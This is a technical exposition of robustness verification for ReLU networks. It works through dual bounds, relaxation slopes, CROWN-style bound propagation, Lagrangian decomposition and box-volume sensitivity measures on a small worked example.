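Take the upper bound on y1 as an example. With c = (−1, 0), the recursion starts at ν⁽²⁾ = (1, 0) and gives ν̂⁽¹⁾ = (1, 1). Both entries are positive, so both neurons use the upper line, and ν⁽¹⁾ = (1/2, 1/2). The next multiplication gives ν̂⁽⁰⁾ = (1, 0). Then J = −1 − 1 − 2 = −4, so −y1 is at least −4 and y1 is at most 4. The lower slope never entered the calculation. The other bounds follow in the same way:

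| Target | c | ν̂⁽¹⁾ | ν⁽¹⁾ | ν̂⁽⁰⁾ | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest y1 | (1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−α, −α) | (−2α, 0) | 1 − 2α |
| Largest y1 | (−1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 0) | −4 |
| Smallest y2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−α, 1/2) | (1/2 − α, −1/2 − α) | −2 if α ≤ 1/2 |
| Largest y2 | (0, −1) | (1, −1) | (1/2, −α) | (1/2 − α, 1/2 + α) | −2 if α ≤ 1/2 |
| Smallest margin | (1, −1) | (0, −2) | (0, −2α) | (−2α, 2α) | 1 − 4α |

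For y1, α = 1/2 gives a lower bound of 0, while α = 0 gives 1, which is exact. If the two neurons have different slopes α₁ and α₂, the bound is 1 − 2·max(α₁, α₂), so lowering only one of them from 1/2 to 0 leaves the bound at 0. For y2, every α up to 1/2 gives the exact range, from −2 to 2. Above 1/2 both bounds get worse, and α = 1 gives −3 to 3.

The common choice α = u/(u − l) = 1/2 gives a lower bound of −1 on the margin, which fails to certify the network. Choosing α = 0 gives a bound of 1, which certifies it, and any α below 1/4 would also work.

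Subtracting the separate output bounds at α = 1/2, y1 ≥ 0 and y2 ≤ 2, would guarantee only a margin of −2.

### Any slope is valid

Every α between 0 and 1 satisfies the dual's constraints, so J is a guaranteed lower bound for any α in that range. This holds even if each unstable neuron has its own slope and the slopes change from one objective to the next.

A verifier can therefore improve α step by step and stop at any time with a valid bound. In *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2024) require this "anytime" property of their solvers. They note that earlier specialized dual solvers came very close to the optimum of the triangle program in a fraction of the time off-the-shelf solvers took. An approximate solution of the primal program does not guarantee a valid bound. If a solver stops early at a feasible point with a margin of 0.5,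 the program's minimum could still be negative.

De Palma and colleagues also use a different form of the dual, in which they keep each variable within known bounds when minimizing the Lagrangian. At the minimum, each variable is at one end of its range, depending on the sign of its coefficient. The minimum is therefore always finite, and any nonnegative multipliers give a usable bound. Wong and Kolter let z and h take any value, so a nonzero coefficient would send the minimum to −∞.

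The dual is linear in its original multipliers, but finding the best α is harder because the slopes of successive layers multiply each other in a deep network. Wong and Kolter so describe the dual network as a non-convex representation of the dual problem. Gradient methods can improve the slopes, but unlike a linear-programming solver, they don't guarantee a global optimum.

### Why verifiers often fix the slope

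Wong and Kolter set α = u/(u − l) instead of searching for the best value. The main advantage is speed. With this choice, an unstable neuron multiplies ν̂ by the same number whether ν̂ is positive or negative, so the dual network is linear. One set of matrix products can then serve many objectives at once. Wong and colleagues use this linearity to compute the bounds for all layers in a single pass through the dual network.

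Wong and Kolter also offer a theoretical motivation, based on conjugate functions. The conjugate of a function f at a point v is the largest value of v·s − f(s) over all s. In this version of the derivation, the ReLU stays exact, and each unstable neuron lowers the bound by

the maximum over z in [l, u] of ν̂·max(0, z) − νz.

This expression is linear on each side of z = 0, so its maximum occurs at l, 0 or u, where its values are −lν, 0 and u(ν̂ − ν). If ν̂ is positive, raising ν increases −lν and decreases u(ν̂ − ν), so the loss is smallest where the two are equal, at ν = uν̂/(u − l). For l = −2, u = 2 and ν̂ = 1, this gives ν = 1/2 and a loss of 1.

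This argument explains the slope u/(u − l) only for positive ν̂, where the upper line already fixes it. When ν̂ is negative and ν = αν̂, the values at l and u are both zero or less, so the loss is zero for every α from 0 to 1. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer u/(u − l) when ν̂ is negative, which is the only case where α is free. It also compares slopes one neuron at a time, which leaves out how a neuron's lower slope affects the bound through the values passed back to earlier layers and the input. The main reason to use the fixed slope is computational, and using it can make a certificate fail, as happens with the margin certificate in the running example.

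### When the dual reaches the optimum

Strong duality means that the best dual bound equals the primal minimum. It holds for ReLU networks with an l-infinity or l-1 ball because the relaxation is then a linear program, and every linear program with a finite minimum has a dual with the same optimal value. For example, the dual gives an upper bound of 4 on y1 over the relaxed program. The relaxed program reaches this bound at the input (1, 0), where z1 = z2 = 1 and the upper lines allow h1 = h2 = 1.5, so that y1 = 1.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 4. Both optima are therefore 4, although the real network outputs only 3 at that input.

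Salman and colleagues prove strong duality more generally, for any convex set of inputs and for activation functions whose relaxations have curved bounds. Their Theorem 4.1 requires the upper and lower bounds on each activation to have a finite Lipschitz constant between l and u, which means their steepness is limited. The ReLU relaxation meets this condition because the slopes of its bounds never exceed 1.

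Textbooks usually prove such a result using Slater's condition, which requires a point that satisfies the nonlinear inequalities strictly. Salman and colleagues show that verification problems can violate this condition. In one of their examples, a neuron has weight 0 and bias −1, but its stated bounds are −1 and 1. Its pre-activation can only be −1, where the upper and lower limits on the ReLU are both zero, so no value lies strictly between them. Similar cases can arise in branch and bound, when an added restriction on a later neuron forces an earlier one to the edge of its range. Linear-programming theory still covers the ReLU examples, but curved relaxations can violate Slater's condition in the same way.

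Their proof avoids Slater's condition by shifting all the constraints slightly. The Lipschitz assumption ensures that the optimum then falls by at most a constant times the size of the shift. This bound is enough to show that finite multipliers reach the optimum.

### Two separate losses

A dual bound can fall short of the truth for two reasons, both of which Wang and colleagues identify as sources of overestimation in their sensitivity measure. The relaxation allows outputs that the network cannot produce, and the verifier may stop at a dual point that isn't optimal. In the running example the two losses occur in different bounds:

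| Quantity | Exact value | Optimum of the linear program | Dual bound at α = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest y1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Largest y1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Smallest y2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Largest y2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Smallest margin | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The gap in the largest y1 comes entirely from the triangle relaxation, so no choice of the slope α can close it. Setting α = 0 closes the gaps in the smallest y1 and the margin, which come entirely from the choice of α.

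The relaxation's share of the gap varies in larger networks too. Salman and colleagues tested classifiers of handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained with Wong and Kolter's bounds. At a radius of 0.1, an exact verifier found that 14.45% of the test images were misclassified or open to attack. The linear program gave an upper bound of 17.24% on that share, and the quick dual bound gave 18.32%. For a classifier trained and tested at a radius of 0.3, the three figures were 59.85%, 60.17% and 66.85%. The relaxation accounted for most of the gap between the exact figure and the quick bound at the smaller radius, and almost none of it at the larger one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the final dual step, because the quick method also used looser bounds for the hidden neurons, while the full method solved a linear program for each of them.

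## Computing the hidden-layer bounds

The linear program needs bounds l and u on every hidden pre-activation before it can bound the output. Loose bounds in an early layer loosen the bounds in every later one.

### One layer at a time

The first hidden layer needs no relaxation because its pre-activations are linear functions of the input. Over the l-infinity ball, the pre-activation of a neuron with weights w and bias b ranges exactly from w·x + b − ε‖w‖₁ to w·x + b + ε‖w‖₁. In the running example, this range is [−2, 2] for both hidden neurons.

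The verifier then relaxes the first hidden layer, treats each pre-activation in the second as the output of a shorter network, and uses the dual objective J to bound it from below and above. It can use these bounds to relax the second layer, bound the third, and continue to the output. Each step is sound if the earlier ones were, because a relaxation built from valid bounds contains every value the real network can produce, but a single wrong bound can invalidate all the later ones.

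Solving a linear program for each of these bounds would tighten them, but Salman and colleagues note that practical networks can have millions of neurons. Solving the relaxed problem exactly in their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years.

### Wong and Kolter's algorithm

Wong and Kolter compute all the bounds in one sweep from the input to the output. With every lower slope fixed at α = u/(u − l), each neuron multiplies by a fixed number: 0 if it is always off, 1 if it is always on and u/(u − l) if it is unstable. Put these numbers on the diagonal of a matrix D⁽ᵏ⁾ for each layer k. The combined effect of the inputs on the pre-activations of layer k is then

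M⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾D⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾W⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ ⋯ D⁽¹⁾W⁽¹⁾.

For one neuron in layer k, let m be its row of M⁽ᵏ⁾. Let ψ be m·x plus the biases of all layers so far, each multiplied by its effect on this neuron. Finally, let aⱼ be the effect of the pre-activation of an earlier unstable neuron j. The bounds are

l = ψ − ε‖m‖₁ + Σ lⱼ·max(0, −aⱼ)

u = ψ + ε‖m‖₁ − Σ lⱼ·max(0, aⱼ),

where the sums run over the unstable neurons in all earlier layers. These are the values of J for c = 1 and c = −1, with the sign of the second one flipped.

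For y1 in the running example, m = (1, 0), ψ = 1 and both aⱼ equal 1/2. The lower bound is 1 − 1 = 0 and the upper bound is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, as in the dual calculation.

To move to the next layer, the algorithm forms D⁽ᵏ⁾ from the new bounds and multiplies the stored matrices by D⁽ᵏ⁾ and W⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾, so it doesn't have to recompute anything from the input. It also starts a new matrix that tracks the effects of layer k's unstable neurons.

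Two parts of this calculation take up most of the computation. Forming M⁽ᵏ⁾ means sending one vector through the network for each input dimension, which takes 784 passes for a 28 × 28 image of a digit and 150,528 for a 224 × 224 color photograph. Each unstable neuron adds another pass that starts at its own layer. The biases take comparatively little computation, since each layer needs only one vector for them. Wong and Kolter describe the explicit passes as the part of their method that scales worst, and consider them infeasible for photographs of that size.

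Networks with few unstable neurons take less computation to analyze and are easier to bound tightly. In a digit classifier that Wong and Kolter trained using their own bounds, about 90% of the neurons in the third hidden layer were always off and very few were unstable.

### Fewer passes with random projections

The formulas require many passes only because they contain sums of absolute values. Wong and colleagues estimate these sums from a small number of random vectors. They draw each entry of a vector r from the standard Cauchy distribution. The product m·r then has the same distribution as ‖m‖₁ times a standard Cauchy variable, whose absolute value has median 1. The median of |m·r| over several draws therefore estimates ‖m‖₁. One pass of r through the network gives m·r for every neuron in the layer, so the number of passes no longer depends on the number of inputs.

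The sums over unstable neurons work the same way, because l·max(0, a) = (l·a − |l·a|)/2 when l is negative. The random entries must be scaled by the lower bounds l, as in the paper's appendix. The main theorem has a different factor.

With a fixed number of random vectors, the computation required grows linearly with network size instead of quadratically. On a single convolutional layer, the exact method ran out of memory on one graphics card at about 50,000 hidden units, while the estimate handled 4.2 million in just under a second.

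The estimate can be too small, however, which can make the resulting bound invalid. Wong and colleagues therefore use it for training and compute the exact formula at test time, when the computer no longer has to store gradients. They also give a version that holds with high probability. For a small digit classifier, making all 6,572 estimates valid with 99% probability takes 2,000 random vectors, in ten groups of 200. This is more than the 784 pixels in the image, so the probabilistic version offers little on a network this small.

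### Interval bounds

Interval bounds are an alternative that needs much less computation. The verifier passes a separate range for each neuron through the layers. To get the lower bound of a weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by the lower end of its input's range and each negative weight by the upper end, then adds the products. The upper bound uses the opposite ends, and a ReLU replaces negative ends with zero. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

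Interval bounds can be loose because they treat each neuron's range as independent of the others. In the running example, h1 and h2 each range over [0, 2], so interval bounds put y1 = h1 + h2 + 1 in [1, 5]. For y1 to reach 5, both hidden neurons would have to output 2 on the same input, but h1 = 2 requires the input (1, 1) and h2 = 2 requires (1, −1).

The dual at α = 1/2 gives [0, 4], so neither range contains the other. The dual has the better upper bound because its upper lines reflect how h1 and h2 depend on the input. Its lower bound is worse because the line h ≥ z/2 allows negative outputs, which the interval [0, 2] excludes. Both ranges are valid, so their intersection [1, 4] is too. The exact range is [1, 3].

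Setting α = 0 for every unstable neuron keeps each relaxed h between 0 and u. The dual bounds are therefore never looser than interval bounds, provided that the hidden-layer bounds come from the same method.

The differences grow when another layer follows. Suppose y1 feeds one more neuron, max(0, y1 − 4.5). Interval bounds put its pre-activation in [−3.5, 0.5], so the neuron is treated as unstable. The dual at α = 1/2 gives [−4.5, −0.5], which proves that the neuron always outputs zero. If the verifier relaxes the neuron with the interval bounds, the upper line is h ≤ (z + 3.5)/8. Even if it uses the dual for the final calculation, it can prove only that the output is at most 0.375.

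In deep networks interval bounds can be useless. Wong and Kolter compared them with the true range for one of their random networks with four hidden layers, at ε = 0.05:

| Output | True range | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| First | [1.81, 1.85] | [−11.68, 13.47] |
| Second | [−1.33, −1.29] | [−16.36, 11.48] |

The interval for the first output is more than 600 times as wide as the true range. Trained networks can behave differently from random ones, and some researchers train networks to have tight interval bounds.

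Some verifiers use interval bounds for the hidden layers and a tighter method for the output. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* illustrates this with a network that has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each and one output. The exact output range is [−33, 18.89], and interval bounds alone give [−56, 32]. Using interval bounds for the hidden neurons but computing the output with relaxed ReLUs and α = 0 gives about [−42, 24.3].

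The paper's own method estimates the hidden-layer ranges by running the network on random inputs. These ranges are usually narrower than those from worst-case methods, and they increased the certified perturbation radius by up to 3.62 times. But random inputs can miss the extremes, so the certificates hold only with a stated confidence, such as 99%.

### Bounds by substitution

Another family of methods arrives at the dual bound without mentioning duality. Bound propagation substitutes one linear bound for each ReLU, layer by layer, until only the input remains. For the upper bound on y1 in the running example, each hidden neuron satisfies h ≤ z/2 + 1, so

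y1 = h1 + h2 + 1 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 3 = x1 + 3 ≤ 4.

For the lower bound, h ≥ αz gives

y1 ≥ α(z1 + z2) + 1 = 1 + 2α·x1 ≥ 1 − 2α.

Both results match the values of J.

The substitution bound and the dual bound match in general because they come from the same arithmetic. A verifier that bounds c·y from below by substitution uses the same line for each neuron as the dual network, so the coefficient of each pre-activation z is −ν. The resulting bound has the same terms as J: lν from the constant term of the upper line, −ν·b from the biases, and the dual-norm term from minimizing over the input ball.

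Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced Fast-Lin, the bound-propagation method with parallel lines, in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*. They derived it without the dual, but point out that it computes the hidden-layer bounds by the same procedure as Wong and Kolter's algorithm.

Fast-Lin was much faster than linear programming, though its bounds were somewhat looser. On a digit classifier with 1,024 neurons per layer, the smallest of the large networks that Weng and colleagues tested, Fast-Lin certified an average l-infinity radius of 0.0308 in 0.16 seconds per image on a single processor core. A method based on linear programming certified 0.0339 in 20.8 seconds.

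A search for the largest certifiable radius has to recompute the hidden-layer bounds at every radius tested, because l and u depend on ε. Weng and colleagues use binary search, while Wong and Kolter use Newton's method, which takes five or six steps.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which picks the lower slope by area, as DeepPoly does, and sets α = 1 when the areas are equal. With the same hidden-layer bounds, both methods therefore return the value of J with every α equal to 0 or 1.

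CROWN certified radii 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin on two large networks, but took roughly twice as long. Part of the extra time comes from the unequal slopes, which require CROWN to use separate matrices for the upper and lower bounds, while Fast-Lin can use one for both. Zhang and colleagues also extended the method to smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, which requires only valid lines above and below each function.

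For a network with m layers of n neurons, they give the total number of operations as O(m²n³), meaning that it grows at most in proportion to m²n³. Bounding one layer takes up to m products of n × n matrices, each requiring about n³ operations, and each of the m layers needs its own bounds. Wong and Kolter's algorithm has the same worst-case growth but takes fewer operations when few neurons are unstable.

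CROWN's rule doesn't always give tighter bounds than Fast-Lin. Both hidden neurons in the running example have u = −l, so the two slopes give relaxations of equal area, and the rule sets α = 1. The lower bound on y1 falls to −1 and the lower bound on the margin falls to −3, both looser than Fast-Lin's.

### Optimizing the slopes

*Fast and Complete* introduced α-CROWN, which optimizes the slopes instead of fixing them by a rule. The bound is a function of the slopes, so standard deep-learning software can compute its gradient. The verifier moves each slope a small step in the direction that raises the bound, resets any slope that leaves the range from 0 to 1, and repeats.

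The margin in the running example has the lower bound 1 − 4α, whose gradient is −4. Starting from α = 1/2 with a step size of 0.05, the slope α goes to 0.3, then 0.1, then 0. The bound rises from −1 to −0.2, then 0.6, then 1. It is positive after two steps, so the verifier can certify the network at that point.

| Method | α in the running example | Range of y1 | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
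| Interval bounds | not used | [1, 5] | 1 |
| Fast-Lin, Wong and Kolter | 1/2 | [0, 4] | −1 |
| CROWN | 1 | [−1, 4] | −3 |
| α-CROWN | 0 after optimization | [1, 4] | 1 |
| Exact values | not used | [1, 3] | 1 |

The interval bound on the margin is exact here because it uses the combined formula 1 + 2·h2, which contains only one hidden neuron.

Optimizing the slopes can help in the hidden layers too. Suppose y1 feeds the neuron max(0, y1 − 0.5). At α = 1/2, the lower bound on its pre-activation is −0.5, so the neuron counts as unstable. At α = 0, the lower bound is 0.5, so the neuron is always on and the relaxation no longer needs a triangle for it.

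*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes α-CROWN as a recursion. Suppose the verifier has a procedure that bounds any linear function of one layer's outputs. It uses this procedure to bound each pre-activation in the next layer, then replaces the ReLUs there with lines whose slopes remain free. Substituting these lines turns a linear function of the new layer's outputs into a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, which the procedure can bound. The verifier then chooses the slopes that give the best bound.

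Giving every lower and upper bound its own slopes takes memory. A layer of 1,000 neurons behind 1,000 unstable ones could have two million slopes. A verifier can save memory by sharing slopes between bounds, which keeps the bounds valid but may make them looser.

Most of the computation is matrix products and convolutions, which graphics processors handle in parallel. *Fast and Complete* used this parallelism to speed up complete verification by up to five times compared with the best verifiers of 2020. According to Chiu and colleagues, bound propagation now scales to networks with millions of neurons. In their 2026 experiments on image classifiers, α-CROWN took between 1.4 and 11 seconds on average.

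### Solving the dual by splitting it up

Dual solvers are another way to get tighter bounds. In 2018, Dvijotham and colleagues proposed keeping the exact ReLU and attaching multipliers to the equations h = max(0, z) and z = Wh + b. According to Salman and colleagues, the method then minimizes the Lagrangian with every variable restricted to its known range. For fixed multipliers, this minimization splits into a separate small problem for each neuron.

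Salman and colleagues prove that the best possible bound from this method is the same as the triangle relaxation's, even though this method keeps the exact ReLU. With the multipliers fixed, each neuron contributes a linear function of the point (z, max(0, z)), and a linear function has the same minimum over the graph of the ReLU as over the triangle around it.

*Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) splits the problem differently, giving each layer its own copy of the variables it shares with its neighbor. It uses multipliers ρ to push the copies toward equal values. Each subproblem then has few enough constraints to be easy to solve, as *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) explains.

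For the upper bound on y1, one piece computes z1 and z2 from the input square, and the other applies the triangle relaxation to its own copies of z1 and z2. With ρ = 0 nothing links the pieces, so the second sets both of its copies to 2 and returns y1 ≤ 5, the interval bound. Every feasible point is optimal for the first piece, so it can return z1 = z2 = 0. The solver changes ρ in proportion to the first piece's values minus the second's, a difference of −2 for each neuron. A step of size 1/4 gives ρ = (−1/2, −1/2), and solving both pieces again gives y1 ≤ 4. This is the optimum of the linear program, so no further step can improve it.

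Bunel and colleagues prove that their bounds are at least as tight as those of earlier dual methods based on Lagrangian relaxation. None of these methods can give a tighter bound than the optimum of the triangle program, so the practical gain is in how close a solver gets to that optimum in a given time. The calculations resemble forward and backward passes through the network, so they run well on graphics processors. The solver can also be stopped at any point and still give a valid bound. Bunel and colleagues update ρ either by supergradient ascent, which is the simple step used above, or by a faster proximal method.

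### Keeping the dependence between neurons

All of these methods construct the relaxation from a separate interval for each hidden neuron. In the running example, the pairs (z1, z2) that the network can produce fill the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, but the two intervals describe a square with twice the area. Within the diamond, h1 + h2 is at most 2, so the exact maximum of y1 is 3. The triangle relaxation cannot give an upper bound this tight.

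*Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) adds this kind of information to Lagrangian decomposition. It describes the hidden layers with zonotopes. A zonotope is the image of a box under a linear map, possibly shifted, and the diamond is a simple example. With this description, each piece of the decomposition becomes the verification of a two-layer network. Solving these pieces exactly is hard, so the paper relaxes them as well. The resulting bounds are tighter and faster to compute than those from linear programming and earlier Lagrangian methods.

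Separate intervals give even looser bounds when the input set is an l-2 ball. The smallest box around an n-dimensional ball has corners √n times as far from the center as the ball's surface, and the lines that replace the ReLUs must be valid for the whole box. The method of Chiu and colleagues also requires the pre-activations to lie in the image of an ellipsoid around the previous layer's outputs. On a small convolutional digit classifier, at an l-2 radius of 0.15, α-CROWN verified 3% of the test images in an average of 2.3 seconds, while the new method verified 69% in 10 seconds. Attacks showed that no method could verify more than 98%.

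## From dual bounds to an output box and a sensitivity measure

Each evaluation of the dual objective bounds one linear function of the outputs. To enclose the whole reachable set, a verifier evaluates the objective twice for every output. Let eᵢ be the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and write J(c) for the dual bound on c·y. As with the linear program, c = eᵢ gives the lower bound on yᵢ, and c = −eᵢ gives the upper bound once its sign is flipped. With m outputs, these 2m evaluations give the output box:

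J(eᵢ) ≤ yᵢ ≤ −J(−eᵢ) for i = 1, …, m.

All 2m bounds hold for every allowed input, so the reachable set lies inside the box.

When the slopes are fixed at u/(u − l), the multipliers for −eᵢ are the negatives of those for eᵢ, so one pass with m columns gives both the lower and upper bounds of the box. A verifier that optimizes the slopes has to treat the 2m bounds separately.

A box works well when a requirement limits each output separately. For example, Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, verify that the first output of a small network stays between −3.7 and −1.5. Checking this requires only the box's interval for the first output. A box works less well for a classifier, whose decision depends on comparisons between outputs.

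### The sensitivity function

Wang and colleagues measure a network's sensitivity around an input x by multiplying the side lengths of the box:

S(x, ε) = ∏ᵢ [−J(−eᵢ) − J(eᵢ)].

They compute J with Wong and Kolter's algorithm, which fixes the slopes at u/(u − l). They then combine the volumes for all the training examples into one number for the network. They hypothesize that a smaller box leaves less room for outputs on the wrong side of a decision boundary.

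In the running example around (0, 0), the fixed slope is α = 1/2. The output box has sides 4 − 0 = 4 in y1 and 2 − (−2) = 4 in y2, so S = 16. The reachable set has an area of only 4.

| Output set | Range of y1 | Range of y2 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable set (a triangle) | [1, 3] | [−2, 2] | 4 |
| Exact box | [1, 3] | [−2, 2] | 8 |
| Dual box, best α | [1, 4] | [−2, 2] | 12 |
| Dual box, α = 1/2 | [0, 4] | [−2, 2] | 16 |
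| Interval box | [1, 5] | [−2, 2] | 16 |

The area grows from 4 for the triangle to 16 for the final box in three steps. The triangle fills only half of the smallest box around it, so using a box adds 4. The linear relaxation raises the upper bound on y1 from 3 to 4, which adds another 4. The fixed slope lowers the lower bound from 1 to 0, which adds the last 4. Better slopes can remove the last error and an exact solver can remove the last two, but the first remains as long as the output is a box.

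The measure can also be exact. Around the clean input (3, 0), both hidden neurons are stable and the outputs are y1 = 2·x1 + 1 and y2 = 2·x2. The reachable set and the dual box are then both the square [5, 9] × [−2, 2], with area 16. By this measure, the network is therefore equally sensitive around (0, 0) and (3, 0), although the true areas are 4 and 16.

### Comparison with exact boxes

Wang and colleagues checked the dual boxes against exact ones computed with Reluplex, the verifier of Katz and colleagues. Reluplex checks whether any allowed input meets a given condition, so they found each side of the exact box by bisection. In the running example, the search for the largest y1 starts between the clean output, 1, and the dual upper bound, 4. Reluplex finds an allowed input with y1 ≥ 2.5, so the maximum lies between 2.5 and 4. It then finds none with y1 ≥ 3.25, so the maximum lies between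 2.5 and 3.25. Each check halves the remaining range, and nine checks locate the maximum to within 0.01.

The query printed in the paper mistakenly uses "and" where it needs "or". As written, it searches for an output that is both below the candidate minimum and above the candidate maximum. No number can be both, so Reluplex would accept any pair of candidates.

The comparison covered close to 200 networks, each at a different minimum of the training loss. For most of them, the dual method overestimated the Reluplex volume by only a small fraction, but the relative error had one large peak. In the running example, this error is (16 − 8)/8, or 100%, and the best α reduces it to 50%.

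Good agreement on small networks may not hold for networks with more outputs, because the errors in the side lengths multiply. If every side is 10% too long, the volume is 33% too large with three outputs and 159% too large with ten. The comparison also does not measure the gap between the exact box and the reachable set, since Reluplex computes a box too.

The dual method is faster than Reluplex. According to Wang and colleagues, a laptop with a graphics processor can evaluate the dual measure very efficiently for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, while Reluplex can take hours on a network of similar size.

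### Sensitivity and training loss

The same paper examines whether networks that fit their training data better are also less sensitive. It uses the Iris data set, which has four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. The networks have three hidden layers of 25 neurons.

To collect many different networks, Wang and colleagues borrowed methods that chemists use to find stable arrangements of atoms. The search starts from random weights and descends to a minimum of the loss. It then looks for saddle points, which resemble mountain passes between two valleys, and follows the steepest path down on each side, adding any new minimum it reaches. It found 763 minima in 20 hours on a laptop.

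For each of these networks, the researchers let every measurement vary by 5%, 10% or 20% of its range in the data and computed the exact box with Reluplex. Their plot for 10% shows that networks with lower loss tended to have smaller boxes, whether averaged over 30 flowers or all 150.

This is a tendency in one small data set, and the paper gives no correlation coefficient for it. The loss also included a penalty on large weights. Large weights tend to stretch the box, so differences in weight size could explain part of the trend. During ordinary training on the same data, sensitivity rose and fell irregularly from one pass through the data to the next, so Wang and colleagues added the box volume to the training loss as a penalty.

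### Boxes and margins

A small output box doesn't prove that a classifier is robust, and the box can include misclassifications even when the classifier is robust. In the running example, even the exact box contains a point with a margin of −1, but the true minimum margin is 1, which the dual bound on the margin itself proves with α = 0.

With the fixed slopes u/(u − l), bounding the margin directly is never worse than reading it off the dual box. The objective J is then concave in c, and doubling c doubles J, so J(a + b) ≥ J(a) + J(b) for any a and b. Setting a = e₁ and b = −e₂ gives

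J(e₁ − e₂) ≥ J(e₁) + J(−e₂).

The left side is the direct bound on the margin y1 − y2, and the right side is the lowest y1 in the box minus the highest y2. In the running example, the two sides are −1 and −2. The optimum of the linear program satisfies the same inequality, with values 1 and −1.

Interval methods benefit from this too. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) merges the last linear layer with the margin before computing the bound, which avoids the looseness that comes from bounding each output separately first.

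A box can be enough to determine robustness if its coordinates are the margins, meaning the differences between each rival output and the correct one. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that the exact box around these differences lies entirely below zero if and only if the classifier is robust on the whole input region. The box doesn't record which values occur together, but robustness only requires every rival output to be below the correct one at every input. Only the largest value of each difference therefore matters, even if the largest values occur at different inputs.

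The box must be tight enough to prove robustness. In a two-layer example from the same paper, the rival class's output minus the correct class's output is at most −0.3, so the classifier is robust. Interval bounds give an upper bound of 0.6 on this difference, which is too loose to prove this.

### What the volume hides

The box's volume depends on features of the outputs that have no effect on a classifier's decisions. Multiplying every output by a positive number s leaves the predictions unchanged but multiplies the volume by sᵐ. Halving the outputs of a ten-class network, for example, makes its box 1,024 times smaller. Adding the same input-dependent quantity to every output also leaves the predictions unchanged, but it can change the box's shape.

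The running example shows both effects. All of these cases use exact boxes with ε = 1, and the network predicts class 1 throughout:

| Case | Sides of the box | Volume | Smallest margin | Share of the clean margin that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network around (0, 0) | 2 and 4 | 8 | 1 | 100% |
| Both outputs halved | 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 100% |
| y2 subtracted from both outputs | 4 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
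| Original network around (3, 0) | 4 and 4 | 16 | 3 | 43% |

In the third case, the second output is always zero, so the volume is zero even though the first output varies from 1 to 5. One very short side can offset any amount of variation in the other outputs. For example, a box with sides of 0.001 and 1,000 has the same volume as a box with two sides of 1.

The last row has the largest volume and the largest worst-case margin. The outputs vary more around (3, 0), but they start further from the decision boundary, and volume does not measure that distance.

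Taking the logarithm of the volume turns the product into a sum, which makes very large and very small volumes easier to compare. Dividing that sum by the number of outputs m gives the average log side length, which can be compared across networks with different m. This average is still minus infinity if any side has length zero, and it still changes when the outputs are rescaled. Reporting the side lengths separately, or only the longest one, shows a long side even when another side is short. Dividing the smallest margin by the clean margin, as in the last column, removes the effect of scale, but only the sign of the smallest margin matters for deciding whether a classifier is robust.

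Trained networks can show the same conflict between volume and robustness. Wang and colleagues compared two handwritten-digit classifiers with the same architecture. They trained one with a penalty on box volume and the other with Wong and Kolter's method, which targets the margins. On test images, the first network had a much smaller volume (8,650 versus 212,000), but the dual bounds failed to prove robustness for 24.5% of the images with the first network and only 14.54% with the second.

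Volume is more useful for comparing different enclosures of the same reachable set. Because the network and the scale of its outputs are the same, a smaller volume means a tighter enclosure. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) uses the total volume of the bounding boxes to compare its method with another verifier given about the same running time.

### Derivatives and Lipschitz constants

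A simpler measure of sensitivity is the size of the Jacobian, the matrix of the outputs' derivatives with respect to the inputs. It takes little computation but describes the network at only one point. In the running example, both hidden neurons are off at the input (−0.5, 0), and the Jacobian there is zero. But the ball of radius 1 around that input contains (0.5, 1), where y1 is 2.5, compared with 1 at the center.

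The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can increase a vector's Euclidean length. Since a ReLU never increases the distance between two points, the product of the layers' spectral norms limits how much the network can stretch any change to the input. Both matrices in the running example have a spectral norm of √2, so the bound is 2, which is exact in this case. In deeper networks the product is often far too large, because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the direction the next layer stretches most.

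Wang and colleagues compared these measures on four digit classifiers that shared an architecture but had different training penalties. The figures are for test images, and the tenth root of the volume gives a rough idea of the length of a typical side:

| Training penalty | Box volume | Tenth root | Jacobian measure | Spectral measure | Images not proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size only | 4.58 × 10¹² | 18.5 | 17.47 | 7.19 | 96.55% |
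| Spectral norm | 7.11 × 10¹³ | 24.3 | 12.49 | 4.17 | 97.53% |
| Jacobian | 4.45 × 10⁷ | 5.8 | 2.75 | 5.07 | 71.73% |
| Box volume | 5.53 × 10³ | 2.4 | 7.75 | 6.83 | 12.62% |

Of the three measures, only volume ranks the networks in the same order as the last column. This is some evidence in favor of volume, but it comes from a single training run per method. Volume and the last column also both rely on Wong and Kolter's bounds, so a network on which those bounds are tight does well on both. The first volume is more than 800 million times the last, but its tenth root, the typical side length, is only about eight times as large.

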